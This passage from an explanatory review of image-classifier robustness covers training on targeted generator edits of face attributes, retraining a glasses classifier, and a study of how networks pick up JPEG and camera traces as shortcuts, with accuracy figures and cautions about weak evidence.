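| Random fine values | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| Fine values chosen to cause errors | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

Training on edits whose fine values were chosen to cause errors improved accuracy on all four attributes by 1 to 2 points. For smiling, errors fell by 21%, from 98 to 77 per 1,000 photos. Random values helped less and lowered accuracy on attribute 4, so most of the benefit seems to have come from targeting the classifier's weaknesses rather than from the extra variety. This is good evidence that training on latent edits can help on real photographs, though the classifiers were small and the photos were only 64 pixels wide. The edits also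 changed many fine features together, so the result does not identify which ones caused the errors.

Targeted edits also helped when the generator rarely produced the relevant variation. Gowal and colleagues trained a generator on coloured digits, 99.9% of which were red. A simple classifier trained with random edits from this generator was 53.6% accurate on digits of all colours, while one trained with targeted edits was 85.0% accurate. With a balanced generator, random edits did slightly better than targeted ones, at 88.6% against 85.1%.

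Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their ResNet glasses classifier, using a mixture of 80% CelebA photos and 20% pictures generated by Detect. Accuracy on held-out generated pictures rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on CelebA stayed at 99.7%.

The retraining therefore did not measurably improve performance on real photos. The perfect score on generated pictures is weak evidence of greater robustness, because the training and test pictures came from the same generator and search. The same vision-language model also labelled the boundary tests among them. Chen and colleagues chose the test pictures at random, so edits of the same face could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

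CelebA could hardly have shown an improvement, though. The classifier was already wrong on only three photos in 1,000, and the test photos follow much the same patterns as the training photos. Real photos with unusual lighting, clothing or frames would be a better test. Waterbirds is such a test because it includes many birds against the wrong background. The UNBOX repair brought a large gain there, but the retraining used real photos rather than generated ones.

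### Traces of the camera

Some features that affect a classifier are nearly invisible. Saving a photo as a JPEG leaves faint patterns that depend on the compression settings, and cameras leave traces too. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Invisible Shortcuts* whether networks learn to use such traces when the traces correlate with what the picture shows.

In one experiment, each ImageNet class was randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings. Each training photo was then compressed using its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. As p rose, the ResNet-50s trained on these photos became more accurate on test photos with the same link between class and compression, but strong links made them less accurate on ordinary test photos. The networks also became more sensitive to traces of resizing and of the camera's make, which the experiment had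 not linked to the classes.

Such links also occur naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, photos of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks in the same way as CLIP on different parts of this collection. Camera traces interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the part with the strongest links.

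They then trained a ResNet-50 with blurring, greyscale and colour changes to make it less sensitive to camera traces. This raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photos, from 34.5% to 37.7% on renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These changes also discourage reliance on colour and texture, so the improvement may have little to do with camera traces.

A second experiment separates the causes better. The researchers left existing networks unchanged and added a layer trained to remove information about compression. This often improved accuracy on the same three kinds of pictures, most of all for the networks most sensitive to camera traces, including CLIP and similar models. It sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive networks such as DINOv2. Reducing reliance on this one kind of feature therefore often made networks more robust.

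A latent edit is unlikely to reveal whether a classifier relies on camera traces. Testers choose edits that visibly change a face, and the same generator produces both pictures in a pair, so any traces the pictures share cannot explain a difference in the classifier's output.

The traces could still distort the test if an edit changes them by accident. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks entirely on pictures from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real ImageNet photos, which suggests that the generator had reproduced traces associated with each class. If StyleGAN2 does the same, an edit that adds glasses might also add traces typical of photos of people with glasses, and saving the original and edited pictures with the same settings would not remove those traces.
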